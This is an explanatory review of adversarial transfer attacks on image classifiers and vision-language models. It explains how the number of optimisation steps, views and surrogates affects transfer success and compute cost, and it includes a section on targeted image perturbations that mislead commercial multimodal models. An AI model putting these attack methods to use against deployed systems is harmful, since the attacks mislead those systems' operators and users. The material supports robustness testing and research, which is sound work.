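# Attack-Time Compute and Adversarial Transfer: Do More Steps and Gradient Passes Help?

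## What does a transfer attack spend computation on?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation. For example, an image classifier may mislabel an altered photograph that any person would still recognize as a washing machine. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such inputs for deep neural networks and noticed that an example made on one network often fooled another that had not been used to make it. On handwritten digits, perturbations made for one small network caused a second, narrower network to misclassify 20.3% of the images, while random noise of larger average size caused no errors. Perturbations made for the narrower network were slightly smaller and caused the first network to misclassify only 6.6%.

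This carrying-over is called transfer, and it lets an attacker attack a model without access to its inner workings. The attacker optimises the input on a surrogate, a model whose inner workings are open, and then tries it on the target, the closed model. Transfer success is the share of inputs made on the surrogate that also succeed on the target. Researchers and developers use the same procedure to measure how robust a model is. The amount of computation matters to them because a test that stops too early can make a weak model look robust.

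### Budget, goal and access

The attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that the test allows. For images, this is usually a limit, written ε, on the change to any single pixel value. Transfer research commonly sets ε to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. A targeted attack, which must produce a chosen wrong output, is harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong output. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, allows 10 optimisation steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

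Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it is tested on. In a query-based attack, the attacker has no gradients, so they send trial inputs to the target and learn from the replies, which may be a score for every class or just the final label. The target's operator can count these queries and cut them off. In a transfer attack, the attacker sends nothing to the target until the input is finished, and does all the computation to craft it on their own hardware. They run an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and can see whether it succeeds there, but they get no feedback on how it would fare on the target.

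### The update, step by step

An attack on a classifier optimises the loss J(x, y), typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for the input x. The loss rises as this probability falls, so an untargeted attack looks for the input with the highest loss inside the perturbation budget. A forward computation through the surrogate gives the loss, and a backward computation then gives its gradient, ∇J, which measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel value.

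Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient once. Their fast gradient sign method adds ε to every pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every one whose gradient is negative:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Using the sign of the gradient suits a per-pixel limit. If the loss is close to linear near the image, each pixel value changes the loss by its gradient times its movement, so the loss rises most when every value moves to the limit in the direction of its gradient's sign, even where the gradient is small. In a linear model with d input values and an average weight magnitude of m, the output shifts by ε × m × d. This shift grows with d even though no value moves by more than ε, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values.

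A network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at the starting image becomes a poor guide further away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and computed the gradient afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

Here α is the step size, and Clip projects the image back into the budget. If a pixel value differs from its original by more than ε, Clip moves it to the nearest allowed value, and it also keeps all values between 0 and 255. For example, under a budget of 16, a pixel value that began at 120 must stay between 104 and 136, so if a step raises it to 136.6, Clip returns it to 136. For a targeted attack, the loss is computed for the chosen wrong label, and the plus sign before α becomes a minus because the attacker wants to reduce that loss.

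This is the basic iterative attack, which later papers call I-FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common name in robustness testing, is nearly the same attack. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as the clipped iterative attack started from a random point near the original image.

The meaning of the number of steps, T, depends on how the experimenter sets the step size, α. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step and, at a budget of 16, took 20 steps, enough to reach the limit. Other researchers set α = ε/T, so that a longer run covers the same distance in smaller steps. With a fixed α, a longer run can travel further, and clipping keeps it within the budget. Without clipping, the 300 steps of 1.6 in Wang and colleagues' targeted setting could move a pixel value by 480, thirty times the budget.

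Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed what happens to each gradient after use. The basic attack throws it away. Their version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g and moves along the sign of that:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero. Raw gradients vary widely in size during a run, so the formula divides each one by the sum of the absolute values of its entries to put all steps on one scale. The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count. The formula reduces to the basic attack when μ is 0, and every earlier gradient keeps its full weight when μ is 1, which was about the best value in the paper's tests. The formula has no clipping because T steps of size α = ε/T cannot exceed the budget.

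Momentum adds some arithmetic per pixel but no extra passes through the surrogate, and it still improved transfer substantially. Dong and colleagues made examples on the image classifier Inception v3 in ten steps and tested them on its successor, Inception v4. The basic attack succeeded 22.8% of the time and the momentum attack, MI-FGSM, 48.8%, though both fooled Inception v3 every time. A curve of success against computation therefore applies only to the update rule used to produce it. Wang and colleagues still use MI-FGSM as the default base for most other methods in their benchmark.

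### Counting passes

The unit of cost is the pass: one forward and one backward computation through one surrogate for one version of the input. The attacks so far make one pass per step. Many later ones make several, because they feed the surrogate altered copies of the current input (resized, shifted, or mixed with another picture, for example) and average the gradients before they update the perturbation. Each copy is a view, and K is the number of views per step. The attacker may also attack an ensemble of n surrogates together. If every surrogate sees every view, then

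passes = T × K × n

An attack with 10 steps, one view and one surrogate takes 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 gradient passes. One with 300 steps, 10 views and 3 surrogates takes 300 × 10 × 3 = 9,000. Comparing only step counts understates the difference, because the second attack has 30 times as many steps but takes 900 times as many passes. Wang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report computational overhead, since many recent attacks transfer better because they compute gradients over several copies of the input.

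The formula has exceptions. Some ensemble attacks use their surrogates one at a time, in random order, so a larger ensemble adds no passes to a step. Other attacks run a loop inside each step. RAP, for instance, searches around the current input for the change that would most weaken the attack before it updates, so it makes far more passes than updates.

### From passes to floating-point operations

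A pass through a large model costs more than a pass through a small one, and the common currency for comparing them is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A transformer, the type of network behind language models and many recent vision models, needs roughly

2 × parameters × tokens

A model's forward computation takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, where tokens are the pieces of text or patches of image that it reads. The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to estimate the compute used by attacks on language models. The rule fails for convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier. They apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so they perform far more operations than twice their number of parameters.

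The usual rule, which comes from training, is that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used in machine learning, derived it layer by layer. In the backward pass, each layer after the first needs two matrix products, each requiring about as much computation as the layer's forward product. One computes the gradient for the layer's weights, which training needs to adjust them, and the other computes the gradient that is passed to the previous layer.

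An attack on the input doesn't change the weights, so it needs the products that carry the gradient back to the pixels but can skip those that give the weight gradients. If the attacker's software does skip them, the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, and the two together take about 4 × parameters × tokens operations, instead of the 6 × parameters × tokens given by the training rule. This seems consistent with *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2026), which puts 20 to 100 steps of PGD at roughly 40 to 200 times the computation of an ordinary prediction, or two forward passes per step.

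If each surrogate is a transformer with 100 million parameters that reads an image as 200 tokens, one forward computation takes 40 billion FLOPs and one attack pass takes 80 billion. The ten-pass run takes 800 billion FLOPs and the 9,000-pass run takes 720 trillion. Using the training rule for the larger run would give 1,080 trillion, which is 50% too high.

Computation is harder to count in attacks on language models, because text is made of discrete tokens that an attacker cannot change by small amounts. In the gradient-based attack whose compute Ehghaghi and colleagues estimated, each step computes one gradient to find promising substitutions, then tests 128 candidates using only forward passes. They conservatively count the gradient as three forward passes, so testing candidates accounts for about 98% of a step's optimisation compute. Counting the gradient as two or four forward passes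 instead changes the compute per step by about 1% for large models and 5% for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters. Counting only gradient passes would miss nearly all the computation in such an attack, so FLOPs are the better measure.

### Why steps, seconds and FLOPs disagree

On the same surrogate, a run of 100 steps with one view per step takes ten times as many steps as a run of 10 steps with 20 views per step. But the second run makes 200 gradient passes to the first run's 100, so it uses twice the FLOPs. Either run could finish first. The second may well be faster, because steps must run one after another while a graphics processor can handle the views within a step in parallel.

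*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) reports figures for several attacks, which show that the number of passes and the running time can be only loosely related. BETAK learns a good starting perturbation using several surrogates. BMAT, the paper's own method, also learns a starting point and adapts the surrogate's weights as it runs.

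| Attack | Backward passes | Running time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 2.68 | 3.21 |
| PGD | 40 | 3.15 | 3.22 |
| RAP | 40 | 3.07 | 3.75 |
| RAP | 400 | 6.91 | 5.46 |
| BMAT | 40 | 4.64 | 7.89 |
| BETAK | 40 | 6.37 | 22.69 |

Quadrupling the number of passes lengthened PGD's run by only 18%, which suggests that much of the measured time was fixed overhead. BETAK took twice as long as PGD for the same 40 passes, and almost as long as RAP took for 400. The amount of work in a backward pass also varies between rows. BMAT needs gradients for the weights as well as the input, so the saving described above does not apply to it.

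Hardware loosens the link further. Epoch AI measured that most architectures used between 30% and 75% of a graphics processor's theoretical capacity, so two runs with equal FLOPs on the same chip could differ in time by a factor of 2.5. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because they do not depend on the chip, the software or the batching. That is a good reason when the question is how much work an attack inherently requires. But FLOPs leave out memory, and an attacker who rents hardware by the hour pays for time. Step counts are the weakest of the three measures, and they can fail even within a single attack: Hou and colleagues reuse stored results for layers whose output has barely changed since the last step, so the steps of one run cost different amounts. (Comparing attacks at equal running time raises problems of its own, which belong with the question of when to stop.)

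### What an attacker can buy

The simplest way to use more computation is to run more steps. The number of gradient passes grows in proportion to the number of steps, and little extra memory is needed, but the steps have to run in sequence. More steps can also overfit the attack to the surrogate, so that further progress on the surrogate no longer helps against the target or even makes the attack less effective there. The attacker cannot detect this from the surrogate.

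Increasing the number of views per step raises the total number of gradient passes at the same rate as increasing the number of steps. The views can run in parallel if memory allows, and they make each update's gradient less erratic.

The compute spent on surrogates is harder to measure. Adding models to the ensemble multiplies the number of passes and requires holding all the models in memory. The benefit is that the perturbation has to work on several models at once. Replacing the surrogate with a better one of the same size adds nothing to T × K × n, but the attacker has to find, train or fine-tune that model before the attack begins. The attacker does this work once and can reuse the model for every later input, so the work per input depends on how many inputs the attacker plans to make.

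## Do more optimisation steps improve transfer?

More steps usually improve transfer, but how long they keep helping depends on the attack. The basic iterative attack transfers best to unseen models when it stops after a step or two. Attacks that stabilise their gradients, using momentum or several views of the input per step, make most of their untargeted gains in the first ten steps and change little after 50. Targeted attacks can keep improving for hundreds of steps.

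In the earliest result, from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that multi-step attacks transferred less well than single-step ones. Adding momentum made multi-step attacks transfer better. In the Inception v4 test described above, Dong and colleagues more than doubled the success of a ten-step attack by changing only how it used each gradient.

That comparison fixed the number of steps at ten, so it could not show whether ten was a good choice. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) point out in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* that ten steps still became the default after the momentum attack appeared, and that nobody had examined how other attacks respond when the number changes.

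### The ten-step default

Zhang and colleagues ran seven untargeted attacks with 1 to 20 steps and a budget of 16 on 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class. They used VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, as the surrogate and averaged success over other classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers.

The success of the basic attack, I-FGSM, kept falling as the number of steps rose from one. The other six attacks improved at first. GIMI-FGSM peaked at 5 steps, while VMI-FGSM was still improving at 20.

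| Attack | What it adds to the basic attack | Success at 10 steps (%) | Success after tuning (%) | Steps chosen for the Google test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing | 36.1 | 51.6 | 2 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 55.6 | 56.7 | 5 |
| NI-FGSM | Momentum, with the gradient taken slightly ahead | 57.4 | 58.6 | – |
| PI-FGSM | Moves the clipped part of the change to neighbouring pixels | 60.2 | 61.0 | 18 |
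| GIMI-FGSM | Trial steps that build up momentum before the run | 60.7 | 61.7 | 4 |
| EMI-FGSM | Momentum from points sampled along the update direction | 65.0 | 67.1 | – |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum corrected with gradients from nearby points | 69.5 | 73.8 | 32 |

The last column comes from a separate test on Google's commercial image-recognition service, using 100 images. Tuning five of the attacks raised their average success rate there from 23.6% to 35.2%. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted other settings, such as the momentum factor, so the number of steps may not account for the whole gain.

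Tuning added no more than 2.1 points on VGG-16 for five of the seven attacks, so ten steps was a reasonable default for them. But the basic attack, which researchers often use as a baseline, gained 15.5 points, so ten steps was a poor default for it. The momentum attack led the basic attack by 19.5 points at ten steps, but by only 5.1 after both were tuned. Much of the apparent benefit of momentum is protection against the harm that extra steps do to the basic attack.

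Step counts also understate the number of gradient passes some attacks use. GIMI-FGSM peaked at 5 steps, but by default it runs 5 trial steps first, so its best run takes 10 passes. VMI-FGSM samples 20 extra points at each step by default. If each point needs one pass on top of the usual one, 10 steps take 210 passes, and the setting for the Google test, with 32 steps and 15 extra points, takes 512.

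Zhang and colleagues' choice of step size complicates the comparison. They divided the budget by the number of steps, so a one-step attack moves a pixel value by the full 16. In ten steps of 1.6, a pixel value whose gradient is positive seven times and negative three times ends only 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 from where it began. A longer run of the basic attack can therefore finish with a smaller perturbation, which could lower success even if the later gradients were just as useful. Momentum makes the direction flip less often, so the momentum attack should lose less of its budget this way.

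Zhang and colleagues explain the decline differently. They propose that gradients computed near the original image transfer better to other models, and tested this by taking large steps early and small ones late. On their exponential schedule, the first of ten steps covers about 63% of the distance and the first three cover about 95%, so the run is close to a three-step attack. With this schedule, the momentum attack's success rate rose from 55.6% to 59.9%, but PI-FGSM's fell from 60.2% to 52.1%, which is consistent with the 18 steps the researchers chose for it in the Google test. The effect also depends on the surrogate. With ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the momentum attack gained only 0.8 points and PI-FGSM gained 0.6.

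### Why settings from short runs mislead

Attacks that average gradients over several views of the image have a setting for how strongly to alter each view. Liang and Pun (2025), in *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, found that the best strength changes with the number of steps. If researchers choose a strength for a ten-step attack and keep it for 100 steps, the mismatched setting may lead them to conclude mistakenly that extra steps do little.

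Liang and Pun first combined the momentum attack with each of five simple image alterations: shifting, rotating, shrinking, adding noise and shuffling blocks. They ran each combination for up to 500 steps at a budget of 16. In one test, the effect of a longer run depended on how much the image was shrunk. The surrogate was a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, the target was another transformer, XCiT-S, and each copy of the image was shrunk by a random factor. When the factor ranged from 0.9 to 1, success fell from 57.0% at 2 steps to 55.9% at 500. When it ranged from 0.5 to 1, success rose from 59.9% to 71.2%.

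Short runs can also put attacks in the wrong order. With ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate and a wider version of it as the target, adding noise was the best of four alterations at 2 steps and the worst at 500:

| Alteration | Best success at 2 steps (%) | Best success at 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 76.0 | 88.5 |
| Rotating | 69.7 | 97.4 |
| Shifting | 68.7 | 98.0 |
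| Shrinking | 68.1 | 90.3 |

Liang and Pun explain that altering an image before passing it to the surrogate is like attacking a slightly different model, and that stronger alterations simulate a wider range of models. A short run cannot fit the perturbation to all of them, so it does better with a narrow range, while a long run can fit more. Very strong alterations simulate models unlike any that people train, and add only noise to the gradient. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Liang and Pun measured how far each alteration shifted the surrogate's output and did not compare the simulated models with real ones.

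They then tuned four published attacks separately for 2, 10, 50 and 100 steps. Admix blends in part of another picture, SSIM adds noise to the image's frequencies, STM changes its style, and BSR cuts it into blocks that it shuffles and rotates. They chose the settings on eight models and measured success on eight others:

| Surrogate | Attack | 2 steps (%) | 10 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) |
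|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Admix | 49.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SSIM | 59.4 | 72.9 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-50 | STM | 63.6 | 75.0 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50 | BSR | 65.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | Admix | 54.7 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | SSIM | 61.6 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | STM | 62.5 | 73.2 | 76.1 | 77.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | BSR | 73.1 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 92.0 |

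Every attack gained between 5 and 18 points from 2 to 10 steps. From 10 to 50 steps, five of the eight rows rose by 2 to 6 points and the other three fell slightly. Going from 50 to 100 steps changed no row by more than 1.7 points. Admix got slightly worse after 10 steps on both surrogates, even with its strength tuned for each number of steps, so tuning does not always prevent a decline in longer runs.

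The later gains look small partly because the success rate is already high. On ResNet-50, BSR failed on 16.6% of trials at 10 steps and 9.3% at 100, so the longer run removed 44% of the failures seen at 10 steps, which is a substantial difference when measuring a model's robustness.

The published settings slightly understate results at both 10 and 100 steps on average, with only weak evidence that they understate long runs more. BSR on ResNet-50 is one of the clearer cases. With its published setting, it rose from 81.8% at 10 steps to 87.5% at 100. With tuning for each length, it rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, so the published setting missed 3.2 points at 100 steps and made the gain from extra steps look smaller than it was. Across all eight rows at 100 steps, tuning helped in six and hurt in two, for an average gain of 1.3 points. At 10 steps the average gain was 0.9.

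The best strength does not rise steadily with more steps, either. For BSR on ResNet-50, the best rotation limit grew from 20 degrees at 2 steps to 40 degrees at 10 steps and 60 degrees at both 50 and 100 steps. On the transformer, it was 20 degrees at 2 and 10 steps, 40 degrees at 50 steps, and 20 degrees again at 100 steps. Some of this variation may be noise, since several strengths can perform almost equally well.

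Tuning also takes compute. For BSR, Liang and Pun tried nine ways of cutting the image and then eight rotation limits, which required 17 sets of adversarial images for each surrogate and each run length. They propose a search that repeatedly halves the range of settings. It relies on success rising and then falling as the alteration gets stronger, a pattern they saw in nearly all their tests. An attacker can search once and use the result for many images, but a researcher who wants a fair curve of success against steps has to repeat the search at every point on the curve.

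### Targeted attacks need hundreds of steps

For years researchers thought that simple targeted attacks transferred badly. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao et al., 2021) argued that earlier researchers had stopped these attacks before they converged. According to the summary in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan et al., 2022), iterative attacks with many more steps and a different loss transferred fairly well and beat more elaborate methods that manipulate a network's internal features.

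Zhao and colleagues also replaced the usual loss with one based directly on the target class's logit, the raw score that a classifier computes before turning scores into probabilities. The improvement over earlier work therefore reflects both the new loss and the longer run. Long runs nevertheless became normal, and Qin and colleagues used 400 steps for every attack in their main experiments, more than the 300 in the benchmark described earlier.

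Qin and colleagues also found that a short run can reverse the ranking of two targeted attacks. Their method, RAP, computes each update after adding the nearby change that most weakens the attack, which favours inputs that stay effective when altered slightly. They added RAP to the momentum attack and to Admix, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and measured targeted success on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 as the number of steps grew. The versions with RAP did slightly worse in the early steps, but they soon overtook the versions without it and were far ahead by the end of the run.

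Because of this slow start, Qin and colleagues tried a late-start version that runs the ordinary attack for about 100 steps before switching RAP on. They suggest that in the early steps the input barely works even on the surrogate, so there is little point in using computation to make it more stable.

These curves compare attacks at equal numbers of steps, but each RAP step takes more gradient passes. In the targeted setting, the search inside each step has a limit of 16 and moves by 2 at a time, which implies eight extra passes per update. With one view per step, a 400-step run therefore takes 3,600 passes for RAP and about 2,800 for its late-start version, compared with 400 for the plain momentum attack. RAP clearly benefits more from additional steps than the attacks it builds on, but testing whether it also benefits more from additional passes would require running the plain momentum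 attack for a few thousand steps.

Targeted success stays well below untargeted success even after many steps. On ResNet-50, Liang and Pun reached 90.7% with untargeted BSR at 100 steps but only 34.1% with targeted BSR at 200, averaged over the same eight models. Their tuning made a large difference to the targeted result, which was only 20.2% with the published setting. The other three attacks averaged between 2.8% and 12.6%. All the targeted runs aimed at a single class, and another class might be easier or harder to reach.

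The best settings also differed between targeted and untargeted attacks. On ResNet-50, Admix, SSIM and STM worked best with weaker alterations in 200-step targeted runs than in 100-step untargeted runs, so a longer run does not always need stronger alterations when the goal also changes.

### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models, also called multimodal large language models or MLLMs, take images as input and reply in words. In a targeted attack, the attacker alters a picture so that the model describes the content of a different picture. The attacker usually does this by making the two pictures produce similar outputs from several open image encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers for a language model.

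*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) reports how the number of steps affects such an attack on six commercial models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model described both pictures in 100 pairs, the altered picture and the picture the attacker wanted it to see. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

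The attack uses five surrogates and five views per step, so each step takes 25 passes. Its step size is fixed at 1 and its budget is 16, so a pixel value can reach the limit after 16 steps. Later steps rearrange the perturbation within the budget.

| Steps | Passes per image | Mean success (%) | Successes out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 69.5 | 417 |
| 300 | 7,500 | 85.5 | 513 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 82.5 | 495 |
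| 500 | 12,500 | 84.5 | 507 |

The attack's success rate rose on all six models between 100 and 300 steps. A developer who stopped a robustness test at 100 steps would have underestimated it by 16 points. Jia and colleagues chose 300 steps as their default because it had the highest mean success rate and took less compute than the longer runs.

### Is there really a peak at 300 steps?

The difference between 300 and 500 steps is 6 successes out of 600, or 1 percentage point. If all 600 trials were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 4 points. The trials are not independent, because the six models were tested on the same 100 altered pictures, and a picture that fools one model is more likely to fool another. In the extreme case where all six always agreed, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the margin would grow to about 10 points. Using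 the same pairs at every step count would narrow the margin somewhat, but calculating by how much would require the outcome for each picture.

This objection does not explain the rise from 100 to 300 steps, which is 96 successes and would be hard to attribute to chance even with only 100 independent trials.

The dip at 400 steps could be chance, even though success fell on every model, because an unlucky set of 100 altered pictures would lower all six results together. Success then recovered by 12 at 500 steps, which would not happen if overfitting were causing a steady decline. Compared with 300 steps, the 500-step run did better on Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, equally well on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse on the other three. The most reasonable reading is that success levels off from about 300 steps, though the data cannot rule out a slow rise or fall.

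The choice of pictures affects the results far more than the choice between 300 and 500 steps. Jia and colleagues also ran the 300-step attack on 1,000 pairs, where its mean success was 75.0%, compared with 85.5% on the 100 pairs. Two rival attacks, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack, also did about 10 points better on the 100 pairs, which suggests that these pictures are easier for every attack, rather than that Jia and colleagues tuned theirs to the smaller set. Harder pictures may need longer runs, and the plateau might then begin later than 300 steps.

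The other settings may also favour 300 steps. Jia and colleagues chose three of them by comparing runs at the default length, then held everything else fixed while they changed the number of steps. Liang and Pun found on image classifiers that the best setting for one length may be wrong for another.

The success rate can also level off while an attack is still improving. Raising a description's similarity score from 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't change the success rate if every score above 0.5 already counts as a success. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack, PRAF-Attack, for 300 steps. At a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 60.8% on GPT-5.4. At 0.9, those rates fell to 20.6% and 3.0%. A curve of success against steps would therefore have much more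 room to rise at the stricter threshold.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also varied the number of steps, using 100 images and four open models, but they reported the results only as a plot, with no numbers and no comment on where the gains end. A later paper cites this experiment as evidence of gains beyond 1,000 steps, but the plot is weak support for a precise claim about runs that long. Wang, Ma and colleagues used 300 steps in their main experiments to match earlier work, and did not argue that 300 was best.

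Changing the number of steps in PRAF-Attack also changes its schedule. Each run has three equal stages, which match a coarse version of the target image, then a finer one, and finally the full-resolution image. A 300-step run spends 100 steps on each stage, while a 1,000-step run spends about 333, so the first 300 steps of the longer run are a different attack from the complete 300-step run. The same is true of every experiment that sets the step size by dividing the budget by the number of steps, including those of Zhang and colleagues and of Liang and Pun. With the fixed step size that Jia and colleagues used, a longer run can continue a shorter one.

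How an attack uses its steps can affect transfer as much as a moderate change in the number of steps. When Wang, Ma and colleagues removed the coarse-to-fine stages but kept the 300 steps, mean success on five models fell from 81.4% to 77.6%. Differences between whole attacks are larger. Jia and colleagues ran five related attacks on the 1,000 pairs with the same surrogates, budget and 300 steps, and mean success on the six commercial models ranged from 34.8% to 75.0%. Some of these attacks make more passes per step than others, so they did not all use the same amount of computation.

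Long runs are practical. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured about 109 seconds per picture for 300 steps of PRAF-Attack on a data-centre GPU. If time grows in proportion to steps, 1,000 steps would take about six minutes per picture.

### How the target affects the gain

Extra steps help most when the target resembles the surrogate. In Liang and Pun's experiments with ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, the rotation attack's success rate rose from 69.7% at 2 steps to 97.4% at 500. The two networks share a design, so adversarial examples optimised on one often work on the other.

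Targeted attacks are especially sensitive to the choice of target model. After 200 steps on ResNet-50, the tuned BSR attack reached its chosen class 69.4% of the time on RegNet-X and 58.8% of the time on ConvNeXt, both convolutional networks like the surrogate. On two transformers, ViT-B/8 and Swin, it succeeded 11.4% and 9.6% of the time. The type of network is only a rough guide, since the attack succeeded just 11.8% of the time on Inception-ResNet-v2, which is also convolutional. Liang and Pun ran these targeted tests only at 200 steps, so the results don't show whether more steps would have raised the low success rates.

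Their untargeted tests on hardened models give a clearer answer. These models had gone through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Liang and Pun attacked eight of them with both 10 and 100 steps:

| Surrogate | Attack | 10 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Admix | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SSIM | 18.6 | 19.9 |
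| ResNet-50 | STM | 20.9 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | BSR | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| ViT-S/16 | Admix | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | SSIM | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | STM | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | BSR | 19.8 | 20.7 |

Ten times as many steps raised success by at most 3.2 points, and slightly lowered it for Admix. Even these gains may overstate the benefit of longer runs, because both run lengths used settings tuned for 100 steps. BSR from ResNet-50 gained 1.2 points here, compared with 7.3 on ordinary models over the same range of steps, where it had far less room to improve. To improve much against these targets, an attacker with more computation would have to use it for something other than extra steps.

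## Why can transfer stall or fall while the surrogate loss keeps improving?

A surrogate's gradient shows the attacker which changes work best on the surrogate. Some of these changes also work on most other models, while others exploit quirks of the surrogate. If an attack makes the changes that transfer early on, later steps can keep improving the surrogate's loss without improving the attack on the target, or can even undo some of its early progress on the target.

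### When does a step help on both models?

Let L_S be the loss on the surrogate and L_T the loss on the target, with lower values better for the attacker, as in a targeted attack. (An untargeted attack raises its loss, which reverses the signs but not the argument.) Let g_S and g_T be the two gradients at the current input x. A step of size η down the surrogate's loss moves the input by −η·g_S. A small movement changes the target's loss by roughly the movement times g_T, so

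L_T(x − η·g_S) − L_T(x) ≈ −η · (g_S · g_T)

The dot product g_S · g_T multiplies the two gradients pixel by pixel and adds up the results. When the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, the dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses. At 90 degrees the step leaves the target's loss unchanged, and beyond that it raises the target's loss. The same step changes the surrogate's loss by about −η‖g_S‖², which is never positive, so the attacker sees progress on the surrogate whatever happens on the target.

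Most of the attacks described so far move along the sign of the gradient, so g_S in the formula becomes sign(g_S). Every pixel value then moves equally far, and the step helps if the signs are right for the pixels that most affect the target's loss.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used this approximation to explain transfer in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. In their explanation, transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies. In tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced attacks that transferred better. But they ran each attack until the surrogate's objective stopped changing, typically after about a hundred steps, so they tested alignment as a way to compare surrogates, not whether it decays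 during a run.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose an input has just two coordinates, a and b, which both start at 0, and the losses are

L_S = ½[(a − 1)² + 0.1(b − 4)²]

L_T = ½[(a − 1)² + 0.1b²]

The surrogate loss is lowest at a = 1, b = 4, and the target loss is lowest at a = 1, b = 0. The attacker runs gradient descent on the surrogate loss, whose gradient is (a − 1, 0.1(b − 4)), with a step size of 0.5. Each step halves the distance from a to 1 but shortens the distance from b to 4 by only 5%.

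| Step | a | b | Surrogate loss | Target loss | g_S · g_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.300 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.847 | 0.127 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.390 | 0.683 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.596 | 0.024 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.533 | 0.029 | −0.020 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.605 | 0.287 | 0.129 | −0.038 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 3.692 | 0.005 | 0.682 | −0.011 |
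| 100 | 1.000 | 3.976 | 0.00003 | 0.791 | −0.001 |

The dot product turns negative at step 3, so the fourth step raises the target's loss. That loss then climbs towards 0.8, well above its starting value. The surrogate's loss falls throughout. The formula is only approximate for steps this large. It predicts that the first step will lower the target's loss by 0.5, but the actual drop is 0.373.

Small changes to the example produce other patterns. If the attacker uses the sign of the gradient, both coordinates move by 0.5 per step, so a no longer gets ahead of b early on. The target's loss then reaches its minimum of 0.05 at step 2 and rises to 0.8 by step 8. If a perturbation budget limits each coordinate's movement to 1, b stops at 1 and the target's loss settles at about 0.05. A budget can therefore make transfer level off instead of falling.

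Transfer can also stall when the two models' losses don't conflict. Suppose the target's loss ignores b but depends on a third coordinate, c, which has no effect on the surrogate. The attack never changes c, so the target's loss levels off at the amount c contributes.

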